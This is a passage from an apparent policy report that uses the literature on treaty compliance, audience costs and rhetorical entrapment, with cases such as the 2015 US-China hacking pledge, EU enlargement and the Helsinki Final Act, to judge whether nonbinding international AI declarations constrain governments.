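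Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this argument against scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. Those scholars concluded that international cooperation needs better management and little punishment. Downs and colleagues compared them to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, hears few wrong notes in either, and decides that cutting rehearsals did no harm, forgetting that an orchestra with less time to rehearse will choose easier music. States likewise tend to choose treaties that are easy for them to keep, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

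Their remedy was to measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which they defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggested two rough substitutes, the situation when states signed and the trend in the years before. They also showed why states might prefer shallow agreements. In their model of a trade agreement, both sides start with tariffs of 100 percent, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

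Several celebrated agreements look shallow by this test. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, limited missile launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, in line with both sides' existing plans. Most of the reductions in chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol restricting them. Governments later tightened the protocol until it required them to phase the chemicals out, so a shallow agreement can lead to a deeper one. Downs and colleagues conceded that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. But the Soviet political system was collapsing, and they doubted that its earlier behaviour was still a fair guide to what it would have done without the treaties. The same doubt applies to AI policy after a change of government, because both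 the earlier trend and the promise came from the previous government.

Political scientists have also used statistics to test whether commitments change governments' behavior or mainly attract governments that would have complied anyway. Currency controls are a long-running example. A government that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for ordinary trade without the Fund's approval. Members could choose when to accept it, and many waited for decades. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions than similar governments that had not, which suggested that the commitment constrained them.

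Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same case and asked whether governments complied because of their commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. Some of those conditions are hard to observe, such as a finance minister's private determination to keep the currency open. She used a statistical model that tried to allow for them and concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty may attract governments already inclined to comply and still make them comply more, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's estimator relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors were distributed. When they matched governments that had made the commitment with similar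 ones that had not, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

The reply makes it hard to claim that selection explains everything, but matching pairs governments only on characteristics that researchers can measure, and von Stein was worried about those they can't. The dispute also concerned a binding obligation, with decades of annual data on many countries, including plenty that had not accepted it. AI declarations have existed for only a few years, there is no agreed measure of restraint, and no participant at Bletchley refused to sign. Statistical studies did not settle the question for Article VIII and are unlikely to settle it for these declarations, so the evidence will have to come from the timing of particular decisions and the reasoning behind them.

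### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for the later understandings on AI between Washington and Beijing is a political pledge about hacking. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, but not ordinary spying. It was firm by the standards of AI declarations, since both governments promised not to do a specific thing. No independent body checked compliance, although the two governments set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

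The pledge seemed to work at first. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that the intrusions it attributed to 72 groups, which it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state, had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. A reader who saw only that figure and the date of the pledge might conclude that the two presidents had persuaded China to give up profitable hacking.

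In FireEye's data, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The earlier trend, which is Downs and colleagues' second substitute, suggests that much of the decline would probably have happened without the pledge. FireEye described the agreement as one point in a longer process, and cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have discouraged officers from hacking for private clients.

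American pressure is the strongest rival explanation. In May 2014, just before the decline began, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing secrets from American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly used what they stole. In late August, American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms, and in September Xi sent a senior security official to Washington for urgent talks. The threat may explain both the pledge and the restraint. If so, China used the pledge to accept terms that it would have met, at least for a while, without one.

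The figures could also mislead in either direction. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so hackers who became stealthier would look like hackers who had stopped. A count also can't show why someone broke into a network, and whether an intrusion broke the pledge depended on its purpose. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, said in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

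Two details suggest the pledge may have had some influence. Chinese officials had not previously accepted Washington's distinction between commercial theft and other espionage, and in November 2015 G20 leaders, including Xi, endorsed a similar rule. The pledge might have extended a decline that had other causes, or helped officials in Beijing who already wanted to rein in freelance hacking. The published counts neither establish nor rule out these effects.

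The restraint didn't last. The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but the following year, as their trade dispute escalated, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their suppliers, in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. Hacking had become less frequent while the threat of sanctions was fresh and relations were worth protecting, and it picked up again once Washington was imposing tariffs anyway, much as a sceptic would have predicted without the pledge.

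## Audience costs: whether leaders pay for breaking their word

Some leaders are punished for breaking their word. A prime minister who abandons a public commitment may lose votes, her party's support or even her job. Fear of this punishment, known as an audience cost, may be enough to make a leader keep a commitment.

### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon tried to explain why states ever believe one another's military threats. Aumann's objection to promises applies to threats too, since a bluffing leader wants the opponent to give way just as much as one who is willing to fight. Fearon modelled a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes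 on.

Suppose a leader would lose 5 by giving up a disputed island and 8 by fighting for it. If nobody is watching, she gives it up. But if she has vowed on television to defend it, and voters would impose a penalty of 4 for retreating, she would lose 9 by retreating, so she fights. An opponent who knows about the penalty has reason to believe her. A leader who would lose 12 by fighting would retreat anyway and suffer the penalty as well, so she will avoid making the vow unless she is fairly sure that the opponent will give way. The vow therefore gives the opponent some evidence that the leader would fight.

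In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make their words credible. They can tie their hands by creating a cost they will bear only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by bearing a cost at the start, whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely if the opponent resists. Martin (2010), in the draft paper *International Institutions*, applied the distinction to weak commitments that states make through institutions.

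A government spends almost nothing to sign an AI declaration, apart from some diplomats' time. It spends more when it funds an AI safety institute, but it could do that and still let its companies race to develop AI. The signature itself can constrain the government only if somebody would punish it for going back on the text.

### What changes with a promise of restraint

Fearon developed the theory to explain threats of war, and a promise to hold back AI development is easier to break quietly. Anyone can see whether an army has crossed a border, but few people can see whether a company tested a model properly or whether a ministry stopped asking for the results. A leader's words stay in the news throughout a crisis, while a summit declaration may be news for a day. Military threats also usually have a trigger ("if the attack continues, we will send troops"), which creates a moment when the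 leader either acts or doesn't, but the AI declarations contain almost no triggers.

Voters may also like the result of a broken promise. A leader who backs down from a threat can look weak, but one who drops a promise to restrain AI companies can say that she is protecting jobs and keeping the country ahead, and voters who see AI as a race may approve. However, keeping a promise of restraint usually takes much less sacrifice than fighting a war, so a smaller penalty might be enough to make a leader keep it.

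The following rule puts these points together. It is this report's own simplification and does not come from Fearon's models. A leader keeps a promise if

c < p × a × (1 − e)

where c is what keeping the promise costs her, p is the chance that people notice a breach, a is the penalty if everyone who noticed blamed her, and e is the share of the public that accepts her excuse. Suppose that c is 3 and a is 10. If p is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1, so she breaks the promise. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 10 × 0.8 = 6.4, so she keeps it.

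Most of the difference between those cases comes from p. With e still at 0.5, raising p to 0.8 raises the penalty to 4, which is enough to make her keep the promise. Lowering e to 0.2 while p stays at 0.2 raises it only to 1.6. If c is above 10, she breaks the promise even when everyone is watching and nobody accepts the excuse. The rule leaves out foreign governments' reactions and any discomfort a leader feels about lying.

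### What survey experiments have measured

Researchers struggle to observe audience costs in real politics because leaders avoid breaking the promises that would bring the largest penalty. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore ran experiments in opinion surveys. He asked Americans to judge a president's response when one country invaded another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to use force and then did nothing. American troops stayed at home in both stories, so the difference in judgments came from the president's words. Judgments were 16 percentage points worse after the empty threat, and the penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

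Tomz established that people disapprove of empty threats, but as Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, he didn't compare that disapproval with what a leader would lose by going to war. In the rule above, he estimated a but not c. Trager and Vavreck measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) ran the closest test of a promise of restraint in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. They reasoned that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In the summer of 2014, they gave versions of Tomz's story to 2,226 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some participants also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed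 with him.

| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | |
| The US would send forces | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who had threatened force and used it. An empty threat lowered the score by 22 points. Levy and colleagues suggested that people might hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", whereas a threat comes with a stated trigger. Participants were also somewhat more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who joined a war had learned something new. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the American public, and 86 percent of participants were under 44, but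 the results were similar when the researchers analysed subgroups separately.

When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint shrank from 12 points to 2, which was not distinguishable from zero. A president who cited new information when dropping a threat did better than one who had never made the threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found the same tendency in 2012, when 39 percent approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33 percent approved of one who had stayed out from the start, but that difference was not statistically significant.

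Audience costs look like a weak constraint on AI promises, since something new happens in the industry every few weeks. A leader who wants to drop a testing commitment can cite a rival's latest model or a classified briefing, and voters can't easily check whether that was the real reason.

The 12-point figure may be too low. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences punish leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place. Levy and colleagues compared the president who broke his promise to stay out with one who had issued a threat, and some participants may have disliked the threat, which would narrow the gap between them. If the two kinds of disapproval simply add up, the penalties of 22 and 12 points imply that inconsistency cost 17 points and the threat 5, since 17 + 5 = 22 and 17 − 5 = 12. On the same assumption, new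 information cut the cost of inconsistency from 17 points to 7, so e would be about 0.6 instead of 0.8. These estimates are rough because people may mind a threat less when the president carries it out.

Researchers also disagree about why people disapprove of leaders who break their word. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, participants who read about either an empty threat or a broken promise to stay out were over 30 points more likely to think that other countries would doubt future American promises. But their view of the president's competence fell sharply after the empty threat and hardly changed after the broken promise. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, described research with Nicholas Sambanis which found that audiences care more about a leader's competence than about the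 country's reputation. The post concluded that earlier studies had overestimated audience costs. If that is right, a leader could safely abandon an AI declaration as long as the new policy looked well judged.

### Promises made to other countries

Unlike a threat, a declaration makes a promise to other governments. In a survey experiment published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin tested whether people mind when their government breaks such a promise. He asked participants about a decision to restrict trade and told only some of them that it violated an international agreement. Learning of the violation made people with weaker views on trade more likely to disapprove, but it barely affected those with strong views. If the same pattern holds for AI, a declaration would have little effect on committed campaigners or committed opponents of regulation, and any audience cost would have to come from people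 who hadn't made up their minds.

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is a closer parallel. Each country chose its own pledge, and the agreement has no legal or economic sanctions for missing it, so enforcement depends largely on other countries' criticism. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether such criticism would matter to Americans. In 2018 they asked 2,884 people to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. They varied how far the government cut emissions and whether "many countries" said that the United States should be ashamed of itself.

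| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval after foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered only when the government had done part of what it promised. People already disapproved of doing nothing, and few faulted a government that had kept its pledge. Without criticism, a government gained only 9 points by making the full cut instead of a small one. If other countries criticised the small cut but not the full one, it gained about 30.

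Governments that signed the AI declarations may often be in this middle position. A country that has opened an AI safety institute but never proposed a risk threshold has done something creditable, and another country's foreign minister might change some voters' minds by calling that inadequate. Criticism can have this effect without a legal duty, but foreign governments must be willing to criticise, which is awkward when most of them have also done only part of the work.

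Governments can also reduce the effect of criticism. Among 1,160 other participants, who read that the government had apologised and promised to do better, the penalty for the small cut was 8 points instead of 22. Telling foreigners not to meddle helped much less. Criticism from allies did no more damage than criticism from other countries. Criticism moved Democrats by 24 points and Republicans by 15, so an administration that cares mainly about Republican voters would have less to fear from it.

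These figures are probably close to the largest effect that criticism could have. Everyone in the experiment read about the criticism, which amounts to setting p at 1, and Tingley and Tomz acknowledged that people who ignore the news might never hear it. They measured approval of a policy and thought the effect on approval of a particular politician might be smaller. Their design also can't show how much the pledge itself mattered, because every participant read that the United States had made one.

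### The missing cases

Historians and political scientists have mostly failed to find audience costs in real crises. In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched the crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders thought it unwise to make threats they couldn't back out of, and voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched earlier words. Voters who worried about national honour did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents didn't seem to understand democratic audiences as the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played a secondary part, the public was hawkish before the leader said anything. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises in 2012 and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

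Defenders of the theory reply that the cases are missing because audience costs are real. If backing down would ruin a leader, she will either keep her word or never give it, so historians will find nobody ruined. Kenneth Schultz therefore called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, according to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018). Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated the costs indirectly, by fitting a model of repeated disputes to each country's behaviour. In their model, countries with higher audience costs start more disputes, because a leader who can't easily back down is more likely to make the opponent yield. They found that the costs depend on press freedom and the rules for removing leaders, as well as on whether the country is a democracy.

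The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both punishment and its absence would fit. It also assumes that leaders are careful about what they promise, which can be checked for AI. If ministers feared punishment at home, their officials should have weakened the wording for that reason, and the drafts and advice behind phrases like "as appropriate" might record it. If the drafts show that officials had other worries, such as losing a signatory, the wording is not evidence of audience costs.

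The critics' finding that voters care more about policy than consistency is a more serious problem. If voters want AI companies to face safety tests, they may punish a government that abolishes the tests, whether or not it signed a declaration. The signature would then have contributed nothing to the government's loss of approval.

### Leaders who don't face voters

Audience cost theory seems to give democracies an advantage, because voters can remove a leader who breaks her word. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that in many autocracies a party committee or a group of generals can also remove the leader. He faces an audience cost if these people can coordinate against him, if they dislike his backing down, and if foreigners can see that they might act. Weeks tested the idea on past disputes and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making credible threats.

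Ordinary citizens may matter too. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did in Tomz's study, but they approved of vague tough talk even when nothing followed it. If the same holds for AI, Chinese leaders could gain some credit at home by endorsing safety in general terms and lose little by not acting on it, while a specific promise would be riskier. But the evidence from both countries concerns threats, which appeal to national pride, and people may care less about a broken promise to be cautious.

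The Chinese case also makes p harder to estimate. State media can leave out a breach that foreign newspapers report, so the public may not hear of it, although senior party officials probably would. Those officials, the audience Weeks describes, could still punish the leader, but foreign governments would have trouble telling whether they were likely to.

### What a survey about AI would have to ask

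A poll that finds wide support for an international AI agreement doesn't measure an audience cost. People can favour an agreement and still forgive a leader who leaves it, just as most of Tingley and Tomz's participants approved of a government that made a fifth of the cut it had promised.

To measure the penalty, researchers could tell everyone in a survey that their government had stopped requiring safety tests, and tell only half of them that it had earlier endorsed a declaration in favour of testing. Any difference in approval between the halves would come from the endorsement. They could then add an excuse, such as a rival country's faster progress, to see how much the difference shrinks. The survey should use the wording of a real declaration, because an invented firm promise would produce a larger penalty than a government is likely to face for abandoning the hedged sentences it signed.

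### Signs that leaders are paying

If audience costs constrain governments, opponents should quote the declaration when a government departs from it. An opposition politician who quotes the declaration the prime minister signed is trying to punish her for inconsistency, not just calling the policy dangerous. It also matters whether newspapers repeat the charge. The ministers who met in Seoul aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds by 10 February 2025, so researchers could search parliamentary records and press coverage from around that date for such criticism.

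If leaders expect to be penalized for breaking a declaration, their officials should also offer excuses. A government that expects no penalty has little reason to explain itself, so a minister who says that circumstances have changed, or that the text never required testing, probably expects one. The excuse may be meant for a foreign audience, though, so explanations given in domestic interviews and in parliament are better evidence of domestic audience costs than those in diplomatic statements.

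A drop in approval is the most direct sign of audience costs, but also the hardest to attribute to the breach. A pollster would need approval ratings for the government's handling of AI from just before and just after the breach became public, in a period without a major AI incident. It would also help to compare them with ratings from a country that adopted the same policy without having endorsed the declaration.

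A change of government weakens all these signs, because a new leader can say that she never made the promise. The American administration that declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025 could say this about the Bletchley Declaration, which the previous administration signed. Voters may accept this excuse, in which case e is close to 1 and the declaration constrains only the politicians who signed it.

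If the penalty is large enough to deter leaders from breaking their word, there will be no breach for opponents to quote and no excuse to record. Evidence of the deterrent effect would then be in the government's own files, for instance a memo warning a minister that a plan to cut back testing would look like a broken promise, followed by a decision to keep the tests.

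## Rhetorical entrapment: being held to one's own words

Voters may never hear about a promise their leader made at a summit, but the governments she made it to will probably remember it, and she has to keep dealing with them. Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), argued that other governments can hold her to her stated principles even when they can't force her to comply and her own voters don't care. He studied the European Union's decision to open membership talks with formerly communist countries. Public support for admitting them was low and falling, so governments could oppose the talks without fear of losing an election. Most member governments were reluctant, but they agreed to the talks anyway.

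### How the trap works

Schimmelfennig began with a community of states that share declared values and judge one another by them. A government endorses these values, perhaps sincerely, perhaps because doing so requires no sacrifice. Years later, its interests conflict with them, and a challenger publicly points out that its policy contradicts what it said. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical action, the strategic use of norm-based arguments to win a dispute. The challenger usually wants something for itself and may not believe in the values either.

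The government now looks for a reply that the rest of the community would accept. If it can't find one, it has to change its policy or let the others conclude that it doesn't mean what it says. A government that changes its policy for this reason is rhetorically entrapped. Schimmelfennig distinguished entrapment from persuasion because an entrapped government has not changed its mind. The opponents of a policy stop opposing it openly, which he called silencing, and try to recover their losses in its details.

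A promise that a government could at first have broken without penalty can therefore become hard to break later. In the rule from the previous section, c < p × a × (1 − e), the challenger raises p by publicising the contradiction and lowers e by discrediting the excuses. The penalty a is a loss of trust and influence with other governments, so it can exist even where voters are indifferent.

### The European Union and its eastern neighbours

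When communist rule collapsed in central and eastern Europe, the European Community (which became the European Union in 1993) had twelve members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to promise the eastern countries membership early and firmly. The other nine held back. About 80 percent of the Community's budget went to farm support and aid to poorer regions. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland were the main beneficiaries, and the candidates were poor and agricultural. Their economic output was only 3 percent of the Union's, by one estimate Schimmelfennig cited, but their productive land equaled 44 percent of its own. France feared that the newcomers would side with Germany. Britain had its own interest in enlargement, since its Conservative governments hoped that a wider Community would be a looser one.

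The reluctant governments also had more bargaining power. Most of the candidates did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while the candidates accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade. Losing this trade would have hurt the candidates far more than the members. Germany couldn't credibly threaten to build a separate bloc with the east either, because central and eastern Europe accounted for 9 percent of its trade and its EU partners for well over half.

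Schimmelfennig reasoned that if states had acted only on interests and power, the eastern countries would have received association agreements, which gave them easier trade but no votes, farm subsidies or regional aid. They did receive these at first, from December 1991, though the members still protected their farming, textiles, coal and steel. The agreements recognised membership as the eastern countries' final objective, but not as the Community's.

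The eastern governments and their supporters then turned to what the Community had said and done in the past.

| Earlier words or conduct | How supporters of enlargement used them |
|---|---|
| The founding treaty called on other European peoples to join and let any European state apply | Eastern ministers described membership as a return to a community they had always belonged to |
| Agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s mentioned future membership | Central European negotiators asked for the same clause |
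| The Community admitted Spain and Portugal largely for political reasons | A Hungarian official argued in 1990 that politics should outweigh economics again |
| Leaders at the Strasbourg summit of December 1989 aimed to overcome "the divisions of Europe" | Eastern governments interpreted this as a promise of membership and contrasted it with the trade barriers they faced |
| In treaties of 1991 France supported the hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland | Hungary's prime minister announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word" |

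People inside the Community used the same method. In August 1991 Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, told member governments that it was "no good making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposing trade concessions on Monday.

Opponents couldn't reject the principle of a Europe open to all its democracies, because their own membership rested on it. They also couldn't easily discredit Václav Havel, the Czech president and former dissident. Their best reply was that new members would keep existing ones from integrating more closely. This argument might embarrass Britain, which wanted looser integration, but Germany and the Commission wanted both enlargement and closer integration.

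The supporters also moved in steps so small that members could not refuse them without embarrassment. The Commission exceeded its instructions by adding to the draft association agreements a statement that they would help the eastern countries join, and no member formally objected. In June 1993 leaders in Copenhagen agreed that the associated countries "shall become members of the European Union", after barely discussing the report that had prepared the decision. Members haggled much harder over minor trade concessions. They began accession negotiations with five countries in March 1998, before settling the reforms that enlargement required. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004 and two more in 2007.

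Schimmelfennig had no direct evidence that fear for their credibility influenced the opponents. The archives were closed, so he relied on public statements and the absence of objections. The closest thing to inside evidence is a memoir by Hubert Védrine, an adviser to French president François Mitterrand. According to Védrine, Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted. France declared its support in bilateral treaties but kept obstructing any official commitment by the Community, which fits entrapment better than a real change in its views.

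### What has to be in place

Five conditions were met in this case. The reluctant governments belonged to a community whose opinion mattered to them, because they bargained with the same partners on every other subject. They had already made a clear commitment. Challengers could confront them in public. The challengers had standing, meaning that other members accepted their right to complain and couldn't easily dismiss their motives. And the reluctant governments had no counter-argument that the others would accept.

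Schimmelfennig later added that challengers can shame a government more easily when the issue concerns what the community is for. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) points out that enlargement was about as favourable a case as he could have chosen, because it determines who belongs to the community.

The fifth condition decides many disputes, and Krebs and Jackson's *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007) explains how it works. It models an argument between a claimant and an opponent in front of a public. The claimant says what the issue is about (the frame) and what should follow from it (the implication). The opponent can dispute either, and is forced to concede only if the public would not take any of the available objections seriously. Krebs and Jackson called this rhetorical coercion because the opponent may concede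 without being convinced.

Krebs and Jackson's example was the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority whose men Israel conscripts. Druze leaders argued that people who share the burden of defending the state deserve equal treatment. Jewish politicians who had long praised military service as the mark of a good citizen struggled to answer. Most other Arab citizens don't serve, so they couldn't make the same argument. Krebs and Jackson advised scholars to study what politicians say, where and to whom, instead of what they really believe, which nobody can establish.

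### Britain and cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode on impact and kill civilians later. Britain used them in Kosovo and Iraq, and its defence ministry wanted to keep them. But Britain had signed the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and liked to be known as a leader of that cause. In November 2006 the press published a leaked letter in which Hilary Benn, the development secretary, told cabinet colleagues that Britain could hardly condemn landmines while defending cluster munitions.

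In February 2007 Britain endorsed the Oslo Declaration, a nonbinding text in which 46 governments committed to agreeing a ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. It soon scrapped two older types but kept two newer ones, arguing that self-destructing bomblets were reliable enough to be acceptable. Britain was disputing whether its commitment covered these weapons, and the answer depended on how often the bomblets failed. Researchers then examined land in southern Lebanon where Israeli forces had fired self-destructing bomblets in 2006, and found that roughly one in ten had failed. The treaty's negotiators also started from a broad definition of cluster munitions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to justify an exception. In May 2008, during the final conference in Dublin, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, overruled the defence ministry and gave up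 all of Britain's cluster munitions.

In 2016 the political scientist Margarita Petrova attributed the change to entrapment combined with what she called normative enticement. Once officials had accepted that the issue was humanitarian, critics could attack each remaining exception, and the prospect of praise for leadership made giving way more attractive. The defence ministry resisted to the end, which suggests that its interests hadn't changed. But Britain gave up less than it appeared to. Several retired commanders said it could do without the weapons, and the treaty allows its members to fight alongside allies that still use them.

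In December 2008, 94 countries signed the cluster munitions treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The United States kept to separate talks that aimed to restrict the weapons without banning them outright. According to Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), the United States, Russia and China all opposed the bans on both mines and cluster munitions. Restraint by these three governments would also matter most for military uses of AI.

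Large powers can be entrapped too. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but in 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban. Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces the change to campaigners and American politicians who repeatedly drew officials into arguing about the harm mines do to civilians, while successive administrations tried to blunt the criticism with gradual concessions. In January 2020, after twenty-five years of such argument, the Trump administration cancelled the policy with a single decision.

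### The Helsinki Final Act

In legal form, the closest precedent for the AI declarations is the nonbinding Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed in August 1975. Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, it endorsed a principle on respect for human rights, which it apparently expected to ignore.

Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record breaches of its human rights provisions and report them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. In January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77, including Havel, cited the Final Act against their own government. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. Signatories held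 review conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, where Western delegations could raise the cases of individual prisoners.

Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act helped to end communist rule, because it gave dissidents a principle their governments had endorsed and gave Western governments a reason to support them. The early results were dismal, though. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sent him to a labour camp. By 1982 they had arrested or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the rest disbanded it. Moscow accepted some damage to its reputation as a result.

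Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, had more to lose from Western disapproval. In 1986 his government proposed to host a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments used the proposal to press for the release of prisoners and freer emigration, and saw progress on both before they agreed to attend. Rhetorical entrapment worked once the Soviet leadership wanted to belong to the community that was judging it.

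Sceptics such as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, writing around the same time as Thomas, attributed the change to economics, arguing that falling growth and the cost of the arms race pushed Moscow to retreat from confrontation with the West. The timing supports them, since the Final Act's text stayed the same from 1975 while Soviet policy changed only when the economic crisis deepened and a reforming leader took office. But economic decline can't explain everything. China reformed its economy in the same decade without tolerating organised dissent, and decline doesn't explain why the opposition in several countries organised around the same document. The Final Act probably had less effect on whether the regimes weakened than on who was ready to take part when they did, and on what terms.

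### Hypocrisy, interests and rivalry

Governments often act against their stated commitments with little difficulty. In 2005 Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared governments' records of repression from 1976 to 1999 with their human rights commitments. They concluded that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that ratification was sometimes associated with worse behaviour. They also found that countries with stronger links to international civil society treated their citizens better. Together, these findings fit entrapment fairly well, since a commitment will do little if nobody can quote it back at the government.

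The European Union can be hypocritical for a long time. Sandra Lavenex, writing in the debate that Leuffen and colleagues organised, described how the Union endorses refugees' right to protection while making it hard for them to arrive and claim it. Schimmelfennig replied that critics find this hypocrisy harder to expose because the Union promises membership to European states but makes no such promise to refugees from elsewhere. His answer preserves the theory but shows how narrow a commitment can be.

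Other scholars think interests explain enlargement well enough. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that it promised existing members long-term economic and security gains at a modest cost. Christina Schneider showed in 2009 how the members also compensated those that expected to lose. Existing members could keep out workers from most of the new countries for up to seven years, and the new members' farmers initially received only a quarter of the usual direct subsidy. These terms weaken the claim that reluctant governments accepted a loss to protect their credibility. But the members negotiated them years after making the promise in 1993, when nobody could yet calculate who would gain or lose. Entrapment therefore seems to explain the promise better than bargaining does, though bargaining seems to better explain the terms.

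The 2024 debate tested whether entrapment still works in harsher conditions. Ulrich Sedelmeier listed eleven episodes since the 1960s in which members of the EU or NATO vetoed a candidate. On Schimmelfennig's theory, a veto should either appeal to the community's values or come from a government that has drifted away from them. Three vetoes fitted the theory, four contradicted it and four were unclear. Greece, a democracy in good standing, blocked North Macedonia for about a decade over its name. Sedelmeier concluded that the community constrained its members less than Schimmelfennig had expected, partly because governments had become more afraid of populist campaigns against enlargement. Schimmelfennig objected that formal vetoes are rare and that members usually express opposition informally, but he conceded that the consensus on who deserved membership had broken down after 2005.

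Thomas Risse argued that a leader who doesn't accept a community's legitimacy, or doesn't care about his reputation in it, can't be trapped by its values. Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, ignored years of reminders about the rule of law but responded to money. In December 2023, after the European Commission released €10.2 billion of frozen funds for Hungary, he left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Schimmelfennig agreed that entrapment fails with leaders who have stopped seeking the West's approval. Risse thought that challengers should then address undecided governments and voters.

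Rivalry can also strengthen rhetorical entrapment. Ukraine applied to join the European Union days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued that his country was fighting for Europe's own values. Within four months the Union had made Ukraine a candidate, after years of refusing to offer it membership. Antoaneta Dimitrova thinks entrapment played a part, because the threat from Russia had been visible for years without producing the same offer, though the war itself is a strong alternative explanation. Either way, Russia was an outsider, and opposing it united the members. With AI, the rivals are the states that would have to restrain themselves, so rivalry divides the community that would have to judge whether they kept their word.

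### How well AI declarations fit the conditions

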